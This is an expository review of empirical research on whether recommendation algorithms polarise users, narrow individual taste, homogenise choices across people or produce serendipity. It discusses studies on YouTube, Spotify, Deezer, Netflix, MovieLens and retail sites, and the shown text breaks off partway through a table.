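Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total, using a copy of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations were on the same side as the previous video, while for others two were on each side.

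Compared with the balanced recommendations, the one-sided ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Nearly all the effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were small shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 towards conservative views on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally partisan or became more extreme, and the increasing extremity made no difference.

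Over a single session, moderates' opinions depended more on whether the videos were liberal or conservative than on whether the videos became more extreme, which is consistent with the results from X. When moderates got one-sided recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the difference disappeared. In the fourth experiment, moderates' opinions also depended on whether the videos were liberal or conservative.

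People spent an average of 23 minutes on Liu and colleagues' site, much longer than in most persuasion experiments but too short to show what years of recommendations do. The researchers also cannot rule out a strong effect on a small group of susceptible people.

### What switching a feed off cannot show

Suppose Omar follows 20 accounts, four of them conservative. Over a year, an algorithmic feed introduces him to five conservative activists, whom he follows. When researchers then move him to a chronological feed, nine of his 25 accounts are conservative. If all the accounts post equally often, 36% of his feed is conservative, compared with 20% before he used the algorithm. An experiment that starts at this point may find that switching the algorithm off changes little, because most of its effect remains in the list of accounts he follows. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer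 an option to switch off personalised ranking, so this option may do more for new users than for people like Omar.

Most of the participants in the Meta experiments had used the platforms for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of that earlier use. They also warn that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them, which they chose not to test for ethical reasons. They found no sign that the effects varied with how long people had been on Facebook, which counts against a slow build-up.

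Experiments in which people leave a platform provide some evidence that the accounts they follow matter, since leaving removes those accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, during the 2020 campaign, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also removes everything else about a platform, including arguments in the comments, so these experiments cannot isolate the role of the accounts.

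Short experiments can also mislead in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the end of their seven weeks on the assigned feed, so their results do not show whether the shift to the right lasted, grew or faded afterward.

Experiments that change individual users' feeds also leave the rest of the platform as it was. Iyer notes that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, so the algorithm could still influence what reached them. Publishers and activists also adapt to ranking. If an algorithm ranks angry posts higher, they may write more of them to reach an audience, and those posts will then appear in both feeds. Comparing the two feeds would not detect that effect, however large it was.

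## Whether streaming services narrow one person's taste

Breadth of taste is the range of music, film or other material that a person enjoys. Researchers can't observe enjoyment directly, so they infer breadth of taste from the variety of what people play. But someone who loves opera and punk may play only quiet piano music at work, and a month of office listening would make her taste look narrow.

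Researchers can't label songs by side, as they can political posts, so Anderson and colleagues place listeners on a scale from generalists, whose songs lie far apart in Spotify's embeddings, to specialists, whose songs lie close together.

A person's position on this scale changes slowly. Subscribers' scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores a month later and at 0.56 a year later, so recommendations did not much change who was a generalist and who was a specialist within a year. But the scores rank each person against others who play a similar number of songs, so the ranks would have stayed the same if recommendations had narrowed everyone's taste equally.

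### Chosen and programmed listening on Spotify

The main data in the same study cover more than 100 million Spotify subscribers, who played songs around 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. The researchers called plays "organic" if they came from searches, people's own collections or playlists made by other users. They called plays "programmed" if they came from personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, radio stations that the software generates from a single song, or playlists that Spotify's staff curate. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening.

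The researchers also compared subscribers whose listening broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 with those whose listening narrowed. The first group had moved towards their own collections and playlists, and away from radio stations, editors' playlists and charts.

Anderson and colleagues present both results as associations, which don't establish that recommendations narrow taste. People may instead turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. Suppose Ana wants two hours of similar music while she works, so on weekday mornings she starts a radio station from one piano piece. At weekends she searches for whatever her friends have mentioned. Her programmed listening is much narrower than her organic listening, but without the radio station she would pick the piano music herself.

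The change over time has a similar problem. If Ana makes new friends and becomes curious about their music, she will search more and her listening will broaden. Her curiosity would explain both changes, even if the recommendations had no effect on her taste.

Organic listening also includes replays of songs that listeners first found through recommendations. The people who broadened their listening by playing more from their own collections may have found some of that music through earlier recommendations.

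The number of songs on each side also affects its score. If a person's songs have nothing in common with one another and she plays each equally often, five songs score 0.45 and twenty score 0.22, where a lower score means broader listening. A subscriber who plays fewer programmed songs than organic ones will therefore tend to look narrower on the programmed side, even if the software chooses as widely as she does. The researchers scored each side on all the plays it contained, however many there were.

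The study compares songs that listeners pick themselves or find in other users' playlists with "programmed" songs, which Spotify's software or staff pick. Programmed songs include those from editors' playlists and charts, so not all of them are personalised. The difference between the two kinds of listening is so widespread that it probably reflects a real pattern in how people use Spotify, but it is weak evidence that the software changed anybody's taste.

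### Why a service might still favour the familiar

Spotify has a commercial reason to care about how widely its subscribers listen. Among its least active subscribers, specialists left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists at a rate 5 points above it. Among highly active subscribers, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below. This does not prove that broadening people's listening would keep them subscribed, since enthusiasm for music may lead people both to listen widely and to stay.

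For one week, Anderson and colleagues randomly varied how Spotify chose songs from seven playlists, each devoted to a decade of music, for 540,000 people on the free version. One method favoured the most popular songs and another favoured songs similar to the person's past listening. Compared with the popularity method, the similarity method increased the number of songs played by 25.66% among specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, and by 10.03% among generalists, who listen to a wide range. It also increased skips by 2.89% among specialists and 4.71% among generalists.

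So recommendations based on similarity beat those based on popularity even for people with broad taste, though by a smaller margin. A company that judged the two methods by a week of plays would choose similarity for everyone. The experiment did not measure whether this choice would narrow anybody's listening, or whether generalists would tire of the recommendations after several months.

### Fewer repeats on Deezer

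The Deezer study, *Follow the guides*, appears to have found the opposite. It followed 8,639 paying subscribers in France through 2019, who averaged about 5,900 plays each. The researchers sorted them into four groups by how they usually reached their songs, and measured repetition by dividing the number of different songs by the number of plays. The last column of the table averages this figure over the hours of the day.

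| Group | Share of listeners | Typical mix of plays: own choice, algorithm, editors | New songs per 100 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the algorithm | 11% | 36%, 58%, 6% | 39 |
| Relies on editors | 8% | 55%, 7%, 38% | 41 |
| Mostly chooses, with some help | 19% | 70%, 23%, 7% | 38 |
| Chooses almost everything | 62% | 94%, 2%, 4% | 28 |

People who chose almost everything themselves repeated songs the most. Heavy users also repeat more, but the self-directed group repeated more than even those other listeners who played as many songs. The study cannot show that guidance caused the others to explore, since people who like new music may seek out guidance.

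The Deezer and Spotify results are compatible because the studies measure different kinds of breadth. Suppose Omar plays 100 different techno tracks once each, while Ana plays one jazz, one punk, one opera, one rap and one folk song 20 times each. Omar has 100 different songs per 100 plays and Ana has five, so Omar is far broader on the Deezer measure. On Spotify's scale, Ana is a generalist and Omar is a specialist. If recommendations mostly supply unfamiliar songs of a familiar kind, they will reduce repetition but still keep a person listening to similar music.

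The Deezer researchers also found that people tended to hear the most repeats in the type of listening they used most. Those who relied on the algorithm heard more repeats in its selections than in editors' playlists, and the reverse was true for those who relied on editors. Averaging all listeners together would hide this pattern. The researchers suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles", since the effect of a recommendation seems to depend on who uses it and for what.

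They then compared the four groups with French radio stations. Most of the stations played fewer than 10 new songs per 100 plays, well below even the most repetitive group of streamers. Only France Musique and FIP, both eclectic and publicly funded, repeated songs less than any of the four groups.

Streaming looks adventurous next to mainstream radio, but the comparison, though fair to the stations' programming, probably overstates how repetitive a radio listener's year is. A station plays far more songs in a year than one person hears, and the share of repeats grows with the number of plays, so somebody who listens for an hour a day hears a smaller share of repeats than the station's figure implies. People also switch stations.

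### What five services suggest for the same playlists

Listening records reflect both what the software recommends and which recommendations people accept. *The Diversity of Music Recommender Systems* (Baracskay et al., 2022) examined the recommendations alone by giving five music services the same three 20-song playlists. One contained only disco by five artists, one contained rock from five decades, and one ranged from the composer Liszt to the rapper Drake. The researchers recorded the first 30 songs each service suggested after each playlist and calculated the average similarity between every pair of songs. A higher average means a narrower selection.

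| | After the disco playlist | After the mixed playlist |
|---|---|---|
| The playlist itself | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Spotify's suggestions | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Pandora's suggestions | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Apple Music's suggestions | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| YouTube Music's suggestions | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Last.fm's suggestions | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Some services suggested a narrower range of songs than the playlists they were given. Spotify's suggestions were narrower than the playlist in all three tests, and after the rock playlist they were about twice as similar to one another as the original songs were. YouTube Music's suggestions were roughly as varied as the playlists. Broader playlists generally led to broader suggestions, though Last.fm was an exception in the mixed test.

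This result fits the narrow programmed listening that Anderson and colleagues found on Spotify, and a preference for background music cannot explain it, because no listeners took part. The test was small, with one artificial playlist at each level of variety. The researchers also calculated similarity from a million Spotify playlists. Spotify's software learns partly from playlists, so this measure may rate Spotify's suggestions as more alike than a measure based on the sound of the songs would.

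### Personalised and popular podcasts

The podcast experiment on Spotify randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of recommendation, which the studies of listening records could not do. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose ten podcasts for the shelf based on each person's music listening and demographic details. For the other, the shelf held the ten podcasts most popular in the person's demographic group.

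Personalisation raised podcast streaming by 28.90%, from about 77 to 99 streams per 1,000 people. The widely quoted 11.51% fall in average entropy, a measure of variety, compares only people who streamed a podcast, so it is not a causal estimate. Across everyone in the experiment, entropy was 21.16% higher with personalisation, mostly because more people listened. The best evidence of narrowing is an estimate that the effective number of categories fell by about 7% among people who would have listened under either system. That estimate depends on correctly identifying those people.

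Podcast labelling adds another uncertainty. Podcast makers choose their own category tags, and the researchers divided each stream equally among the tags. "World's Best Parents" has four: comedy, educational, kids and family, and stories. Someone who streams only that podcast has an effective number of four categories, while someone who streams one football podcast and one crime podcast, each with a single tag, has two. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people streaming podcasts with fewer tags.

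The study's other main result is a 5.96% rise in what the researchers call aggregate diversity, which measures how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average listener's mix. Personalisation made listeners less alike, which could happen even if each listener's range narrowed. The figure also excludes everyone who streamed nothing, so the newcomers may account for part of the rise.

The difference was largest on the home screen, where the researchers had intervened. Among people who streamed podcasts from there, the entropy of those streams was 17.70% lower with personalisation. Among people who streamed from elsewhere in the app, such as the search page, it was only 3.31% lower. The second difference might mean that recommendations influence what people look for, but it could also arise without any change in taste, for example when someone discovers a football podcast on the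 home screen and returns to it through the search page.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalised suggestions apparently changed what people tried but not their later habits. The follow-up cannot show what years of personalisation would do, because Spotify briefly removed the shelf and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May.

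### Films on MovieLens

The film site MovieLens asks people to rate films and recommends others based on their ratings. Nguyen (2014) and his colleagues divided each person's history on the site into blocks of ten consecutive ratings and used detailed content tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They left out each person's first 15 ratings, which the site asks for to learn about new users, and those from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining.

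*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) compared people who had taken film recommendations in at least half of their blocks of ratings with people who had never taken any. The recommendations became slightly narrower over time, and the films that people rated also became narrower. The narrowing was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, and the followers also rated films more positively.

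Nguyen concludes that people's tastes narrow naturally as they develop preferences, and that a recommender can slow the narrowing. Tastes might narrow without a recommender because, as in the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, people who dislike risk stay close to films they already know they enjoy. A simpler explanation is that a person who begins with famous films of every kind may run out of them and move on to lesser-known films in a favourite genre.

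The study is better evidence that narrowing can happen without a recommender than that recommenders reduce it. People chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious from the start. The result also depends on the baseline, because the people who followed recommendations narrowed over time but stayed broader than those who ignored them.

### Netflix against simpler and older versions of itself

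The strongest recent evidence on video comes from Netflix, though much of it concerns the whole audience rather than individual viewers. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how much viewing Netflix would lose with simpler recommenders and how concentrated viewing would become. They fitted their model to viewing in February and March 2025, when members in the United States could choose from about 7,000 titles. Their main measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, which they also convert into an effective number of titles.

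| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in concentration | Change in effective number of titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random suggestions | −2.5% | about +3% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | +42.5% | about −30% |
| Matrix factorisation | +37.5% | about −27% |

The current system therefore spreads the audience over many more titles than the two simpler systems would, and nearly as many as random suggestions would. The researchers used a basic matrix factorisation system and did not tune it, so the comparison probably exaggerates the progress since Netflix used that method.

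These figures cannot show whether any one member watches a wide range, because the current system could spread the audience across many titles by giving each member a different narrow selection.

The 2025 experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers addresses the question more directly, because it counted the titles each person played. Aridor and colleagues found that people with the continually updated recommender played 1.2% more distinct titles over 60 days than people with the frozen one. A person who would have played 20 titles would play about 20.24. Total plays, which count each episode of a series separately, rose by only 0.62%, so the extra variety did not come just from people watching more of the same series.

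This is good evidence that recent improvements at Netflix did not reduce the number of titles people try. It is weaker evidence about the variety of those titles, because somebody who adds a fifth crime drama to four others has played more titles without broadening her taste. People also finished or watched a substantial part of 1.3% more titles, but on average they did not like the titles they played any better. They may have found the additional titles only moderately appealing.

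### How much the comparison decides

Recommendations tend to look narrow compared with a person's own searches or a list of popular podcasts, and broad compared with mainstream radio or the habits of people who ignore recommendations. This is partly because the alternatives themselves differ in range. A list of the ten most popular podcasts is likely to cover several subjects because it has to suit many people, but the same need may lead a radio station to repeat a short list of songs.

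Other field experiments show the same dependence. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Lee and Hosanagar, which found that introducing recommendations left the variety of individual shoppers' purchases unchanged or slightly higher. They also cite a news website experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, in which personalisation reduced the variety of what individuals read, even in sections that were not personalised. The two experiments' results need not match, because the first added recommendations where people had none and the second personalised a selection that editors had already made.

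For streaming, the most informative comparison would be between people who get recommendations and people who don't. Spotify had part of such a comparison in 2019. It keeps some subscribers out of all home-screen experiments, and those people never saw the podcast shelf, but Holtz and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Including them would have shown whether the personalised list narrowed people's listening compared with having no shelf, or whether both lists broadened it and the popular list did so more.

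For music, such an experiment would have to run for much longer than two weeks. New subscribers would be the best participants, because earlier recommendations have helped fill existing subscribers' collections. Researchers would also need to compare equal numbers of plays and report both repetition and musical distance, since a service that replaced Ana's five favourite songs with 100 piano pieces would reduce repetition but also reduce the musical distance between the songs she hears.

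## Whether recommendations make people's choices more alike

Homogenisation means different people's choices become more alike. If Ana's and Omar's playlists fill up with the same ten hits, their listening has homogenised, even if each now plays more artists than before. A likely cause is popularity bias, in which a recommender suggests popular items more often than their appeal alone would justify.

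This worry is the opposite of the filter bubble, in which personalisation separates people from one another, but both can be true because people's choices can become more alike on average while groups grow further apart. Suppose Ana and Ben like jazz, and Omar and Dev like metal. The overlap between two people's songs is 0.2 if they like the same genre and 0.1 if they don't. Then a service starts recommending much the same jazz to both jazz fans and much the same metal to both metal fans. Overlap rises to 0.8 within each genre and falls to 0 between them. The average over all six pairs of people doubles from 0.13 to 0.27, although the jazz fans and the metal fans no longer have any songs in common.

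Real recommendations do not always divide people this way. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Hosanagar and others in which recommendations brought people closer both to those with similar tastes and to those with different ones.

### New to each customer, the same for all of them

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar simulated shoppers to explain why people say recommendations help them discover things while total sales concentrate on fewer products. Each customer finds something new, but customers tend to find the same new things because collaborative filtering rarely suggests products with few past sales.

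Suppose a shop sells two equally appealing novels, A and B, and 100 customers each buy the one they prefer, so each novel sells 50 copies. Now suppose the shop recommends whichever novel is ahead. A happens to sell one more copy in the first hour, so the shop recommends A, and 40% of the customers who chose B buy A as well. A sells 70 copies and B still sells 50. The average customer now buys 1.2 novels instead of 1, but A's share of sales has risen from 50% to 58%. A's larger lead also keeps the shop recommending it. If B had been ahead in the first hour, B would have become the bestseller.

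Lee and Hosanagar tested this prediction with a randomised experiment in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017; journal version 2019). For two weeks in August 2013, the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers showed about 137,000 visitors a panel of products that buyers of the item on the page had also bought. About 125,000 others saw products that viewers of the item had also viewed, and 876,000 saw no recommendations. The table compares visitors who saw the "also bought" panel with those who saw no recommendations. The retailer sorted its products into hundreds of subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers.

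| | No recommendations | "Also purchased" panel |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling subcategory's share of purchases | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Five best-selling subcategories' share | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Other subcategories that share a buyer with one of the top five, on average | 36.2 | 51.8 |
| Gini coefficient for purchases of films, music and books | 0.846 | 0.902 |
| Items per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |

Sales became more concentrated, as the model predicted, while customers bought across more combinations of subcategories. The "also viewed" panel concentrated sales less. For films, music and books, it raised the Gini coefficient to only 0.853, which was not statistically significant.

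The evidence on individuals is weaker than the evidence on total sales. Fewer than 2% of visitors bought anything, and most buyers bought one item, which leaves little variety to measure. The variety of each person's purchases did not change consistently across the retailer's 16 main categories. It did rise among film buyers, even as their purchases became more like one another's. Comedy was the top genre with the "also purchased" panel, and its share of film purchases was 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the top genre without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar suggest that the software may have recommended comedies more often, or that people may trust recommendations more for comedy.

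Less popular subcategories also sold more in absolute terms when the site showed recommendations, but bestsellers gained more. For a small producer, higher sales can lower the cost of each unit, as Lee and Hosanagar point out, but a smaller market share means fewer customers have the product in mind. The experiment was short, and because it tested standard collaborative filters of the time, it provides little evidence about systems that correct for popularity.

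### Songs with a visible download count

Popularity can also grow without any personalised software, because people can see what others chose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

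This design let the researchers see how the same songs fared in eight separate worlds. They measured how unpredictable a song's success was by averaging the difference in its market share across all pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 10% of downloads in one world, 3% in a second and 2% in a third would score 5.3 percentage points.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds, where listeners could see download counts, than in the group without counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Quality still mattered, since the songs that did best in the group without counts rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well. But Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible, so a hit can look inevitable afterwards even though another song might have taken its place.

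The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid. In the second version, participants who could see download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second version. Salganik and colleagues attribute the increase to a stronger social signal, but position on the page may explain part of it, because the typical participant listened to only one song and people tend to start at the top of a list. The second version worked much like a popularity list on a streaming service.

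*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up by Salganik and Watts, gave participants false information about songs' popularity. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Popularity bias can therefore harm listeners as well as the bands that lose out.

Outside the laboratory, people also learn about music from friends and people they follow. In an analysis of public Spotify playlists and follower links, listeners were more likely to take up artists from people with similar taste, but people with less similar taste introduced them to more new artists (Linköping University, 2025). This influence might make friends' listening more alike without leading a whole country to listen to the same songs.

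### What the recommendation tells people

The retail and music experiments both measure concentration well, but they can't show how the tastes of different people move towards one another. Anwar and colleagues simulated this by giving every item a quality and a position on a scale of genre. A user's enjoyment is

enjoyment = quality − distance between the item's genre and the user's preferred genre

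An item with a quality of 100 at position 4 is worth 97 to a user who prefers position 1 and 88 to a user who prefers position −8. Users know an item's quality and genre only roughly, so they combine their own impressions with any information from the recommender. In each run, 1,000 users consumed one new item in each of 100 rounds. The table shows how different kinds of information changed the outcome compared with no recommendations.

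| What the recommender tells users | Differences between users | Variety within each user's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each item's exact genre | Larger | Smaller |
| Each item's exact quality | Smaller | Larger |
| How often people, or similar people, have consumed each item | Smaller | About the same |
| How popular each item is within its own genre | Smaller | Larger |
| Which items combine apparent quality with an unusual genre | Larger | Larger |

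The third row covers ordinary systems that learn from past behaviour. Most of the simulated users prefer genres near the middle of the scale, so the feedback loop favours items there. Users with unusual tastes move furthest towards the middle, and their consumption becomes more varied because they add mainstream items to their niche ones. Users who were already near the middle end up with slightly less variety. These effects roughly cancel out, so average variety hardly changes.

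Exact information about genre has the opposite effect, because users can then find what they already like. So a system that matches people to genres very well can produce something like a filter bubble, while one that mainly counts plays makes people's choices more alike. The simulation is simplified in two ways. All users give the same weight to each kind of information, and the supply of new items doesn't respond to demand, whereas real musicians and studios can copy whatever is selling.

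### Joining Spotify

George Knox and Hannes Datta of Tilburg University compared pairs of listeners before and after they joined Spotify to see whether their listening became more alike. Their main result changed between versions of the work. *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior* (2017), written with Bronnenberg, reported that Spotify made listeners less similar, an effect that lasted at least five months. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reported that it made them more similar.

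The 2020 version explains how both can be right. People play a wider variety of music after joining Spotify, and larger collections overlap more by chance. Suppose two listeners each pick 10 artists at random out of 100. On average, they share one of the 19 artists picked between them, an overlap of about 0.05. If each picks 20, they share four of 36, an overlap of 0.11. The overlap doubles even though nobody has steered them towards the same artists. After adjusting for this expansion, Knox and Datta found that listeners became less similar after joining Spotify, with stronger effects among heavy users.

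The unadjusted figure is more useful for predicting whether two colleagues will have music in common. To judge whether a service steers people to the same songs, the adjusted figure is better, though the adjustment relies on the false assumption that people would otherwise have added music at random.

Later versions put more emphasis on steering. *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (Knox and Datta, 2023) examines whether Spotify makes people's listening more alike by focusing it on artists that the service promotes. The Marketing Science Institute, which published that version, concludes in *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?* that streaming algorithms seem to make people's listening more alike and to favour promoted artists, but leave the diversity of the whole audience's listening largely unchanged.

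None of these versions isolates the effect of recommendations. Somebody who joins Spotify gets recommendations, editors' playlists, a catalogue of tens of millions of songs and the freedom to try a song without paying for it, all at once. Cheap access may also reduce listening to hits. *Changing Their Tune*, a related paper by the same team (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018), found that new Spotify users listened to 16% fewer top artists in their first two weeks and 7 to 9% fewer in the longer run.

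### Local and foreign music, film and television

*Cultural Divergence in popular music* (2021) found that music consumption on Spotify had become more diverse across countries. For music at least, this is evidence against the common fear that global platforms will give every country the same songs and series. But countries can diverge while the people within each become more alike, as would happen if French listeners all turned to the same French rappers and Italian listeners to the same Italian singers.

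Surveys of individuals give different results. Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used French data from 2018 to compare people who used streaming platforms with otherwise similar people who did not. Streaming users had more diverse and more cosmopolitan tastes in music, films and television. The difference was by far the largest for television, possibly because broadcasters had offered few foreign series and streaming services offered many. The comparison accounts only for differences the survey recorded, so an unrecorded difference, such as streaming users being more curious about other countries, could explain part of the result.

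People's viewing can become more international while also becoming more alike across countries. If a French viewer and a Brazilian viewer both start watching the same Korean drama, each has broadened their viewing, but they have more in common. Most of this evidence also concerns streaming as a whole, so it can't show whether recommendations or the larger catalogue produced the change.

### Why some recommenders spread attention

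Compared with lists of popular items, Netflix's recommender spreads viewing over more titles, and Spotify's personalised podcast shelf made listeners less alike. A popularity list directs everybody to the same few items, so almost any personalised system will look diverse in comparison. These results don't contradict the retail experiment, because its shoppers without recommendations saw no bestseller list. They looked for whatever they needed, from speakers to pet food, and those needs varied widely.

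The data a system learns from also matter. Lee and Hosanagar list eight earlier studies. Four found that recommendations spread consumption across more items, two found that they concentrated it, and two found that the result depended on the algorithm. None of the eight randomly assigned real customers to see recommendations or not. In one of the two mixed studies, collaborative filtering concentrated consumption, while software that compared the items' features spread it out. That fits Fleder and Hosanagar's explanation, since software that compares features can recommend a book that nobody has bought yet.

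Recommendations influence people partly by persuading them that something is good. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on more than 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens. They took the 750 films that the site's software rated highest for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. Over six months, people watched 1.2% of the films the researchers neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those they only asked about in surveys, and 3.0% of those the site recommended. Asking about a film raised viewing only slightly, so most of the effect of a recommendation seems to come from what it implies about the film's quality.

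Showing everyone the same information, such as a chart or a download count, makes their choices more alike. Predictions tailored to each person can make choices less alike, if the system has enough data to distinguish that person's taste from the average. It usually doesn't have enough data on new users, so the safest prediction for them is something already popular.

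## Serendipity: what it is and whether it can be designed

A popular song is a safe recommendation, but the listener may well know it already. Platforms also want to recommend things that people would not have found themselves, and researchers call such a find serendipity.

### The word and its three conditions

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of January 1754. He took it from a Persian fairy tale, *The Three Princes of Serendip*, whose heroes keep discovering things they were not looking for, by what he called "accidents and sagacity". In Walpole's example, one prince works out that a mule blind in its right eye had travelled the road, because the animal ate the grass only on the left, where it was worse. The prince needed luck to find the grass and good judgement to see what it meant. The sociologist Robert K. Merton and Elinor Barber traced the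 word's history in *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, which they finished in 1958. By then some dictionaries defined serendipity as a personal gift and others as little more than luck.

Under most definitions, a find is serendipitous if it is unexpected, valuable, and not something the person was looking for. These conditions distinguish serendipity from three things people often confuse with it.

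A random recommendation can be surprising without being valuable. If an app plays Ana a song picked at random from tens of millions, she will not expect it, but she will probably skip it.

Novelty only means that the person did not know the item. A music app may show Ana her favourite band's new album on the morning it is released. The album is new to her and she loves it, but it doesn't surprise her, because she had been waiting for it for months.

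Diversity is a property of a set of items, but whether an item is serendipitous depends on the person who receives it. If Ana plays the same ten genres every week, a playlist with one song from each is very diverse but may not surprise her. A less diverse playlist of only piano music could introduce her to a composer she would never have looked for.

A find may not even need to be new to be serendipitous. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, interviewed 17 people in Belgium about valuable finds they had made through services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They concluded that a find is serendipitous when a person comes across it unintentionally and it feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. A find can be refreshing because it revives an old taste, as when Ana hears a band she loved at fifteen and had forgotten.

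The interviews also help with a contradiction in the research. Researchers often measure relevance as similarity to a person's past choices and novelty as distance from them, so a serendipitous item has to be both similar to those choices and different from them. But a song can move Ana without resembling anything she has played, so its value to her need not depend on similarity. Ten of the 17 people interviewed were aged 20 to 30, and some knew the interviewer. Interviews on this scale can show what people mean by serendipity, but not how often it happens.

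### Turning serendipity into a score

Researchers usually measure serendipity by comparing a recommender with a simple system that stands for what people would have found anyway. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known version of this method to a 2010 paper by Ge and others, which counts the useful recommendations that the simple system missed. Suppose an app recommends ten songs to Ana, and the simple system is a popularity list that includes six of them. She likes two of the other four, so the score is 2/10 = 0.2. If the simple system instead picks songs similar to her past plays, and its picks include nine of the ten, the score can't be higher than 0.1. The score therefore depends heavily on which simple system the researchers choose.

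Vente and colleagues propose a score that takes account of popularity and similarity together. They place every item on two scales from 0 to 1, one for its popularity and one for its similarity to the person's history. An item is an obvious choice if no other item is both more popular and more similar. The score for any other item is its distance from the nearest obvious choice:

distance = √[(difference in popularity)² + (difference in similarity)²]

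Suppose the obvious choices for Ana are song A (popularity 1, similarity 0.2), song B (popularity 0.6, similarity 0.7) and song C (popularity 0.1, similarity 1). The app recommends three other songs, and B is the nearest obvious choice to each of them.

| Song | Popularity | Similarity | Distance from B | Does Ana like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.14 | Yes |
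| F | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | No |

Song F, the random song, is the furthest from the obvious choices, but it doesn't count towards the score because Ana doesn't like it. Her score is the average for songs D and E, 0.32.

Vente and colleagues tested the new score with five algorithms on five datasets. On one news dataset, random suggestions beat the most accurate algorithm on an older surprise score, 5.50 to 5.28, although almost none of the random suggestions matched what people read. On the new score, random suggestions got 0.004 and the most accurate algorithm got 0.234. The older score failed because the researchers' version of it ignored whether people wanted the items, which the 2010 method takes into account.

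The new score may not add much to ordinary accuracy, though, because both ranked the five algorithms in the same order on all five datasets.

Calculating serendipity from old records has a deeper problem. Researchers hide part of each person's history and check whether the software can predict it, so a recommendation counts as a success only if the person had already found the item. One viewer in the study mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers but had also seen *Retroactive*, an obscure 1997 science fiction film. Recommending it would earn a high score, even though the viewer found it without the algorithm being tested. Recommending a film the viewer would have loved but never found would earn nothing.

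### Whether surprise pleases people

Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, surveyed 475 MovieLens users and compared eight definitions of serendipity. Under most of the definitions, serendipitous films tended to broaden people's preferences, but serendipity did not predict greater satisfaction under any of them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger survey on the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Each person saw one recommended product and rated it on nine questions, and 2,348 of the 3,039 participants gave usable answers. Satisfaction was most closely linked to people saying that the product was a pleasant surprise, came at the right time and matched their interests.

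The link between pleasant surprise and satisfaction is partly built into the question. The Chinese word the researchers used for serendipity combines surprise with delight, and people who are delighted with a product are likely to be satisfied with it. Unexpectedness alone was much more weakly linked to satisfaction. In their statistical model, a one standard deviation increase in unexpectedness went with an increase of about 0.07 standard deviations in satisfaction, compared with roughly 0.35 for relevance.

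The survey also included an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four algorithms. The table gives the average rank of each group's answers among all 2,348, so a figure above about 1,174 is better than average.

| How the algorithm chose the product | Unexpected | Relevant | Pleasant surprise | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks from everyone | 1,301 | 1,048 | 1,062 | 1,013 |
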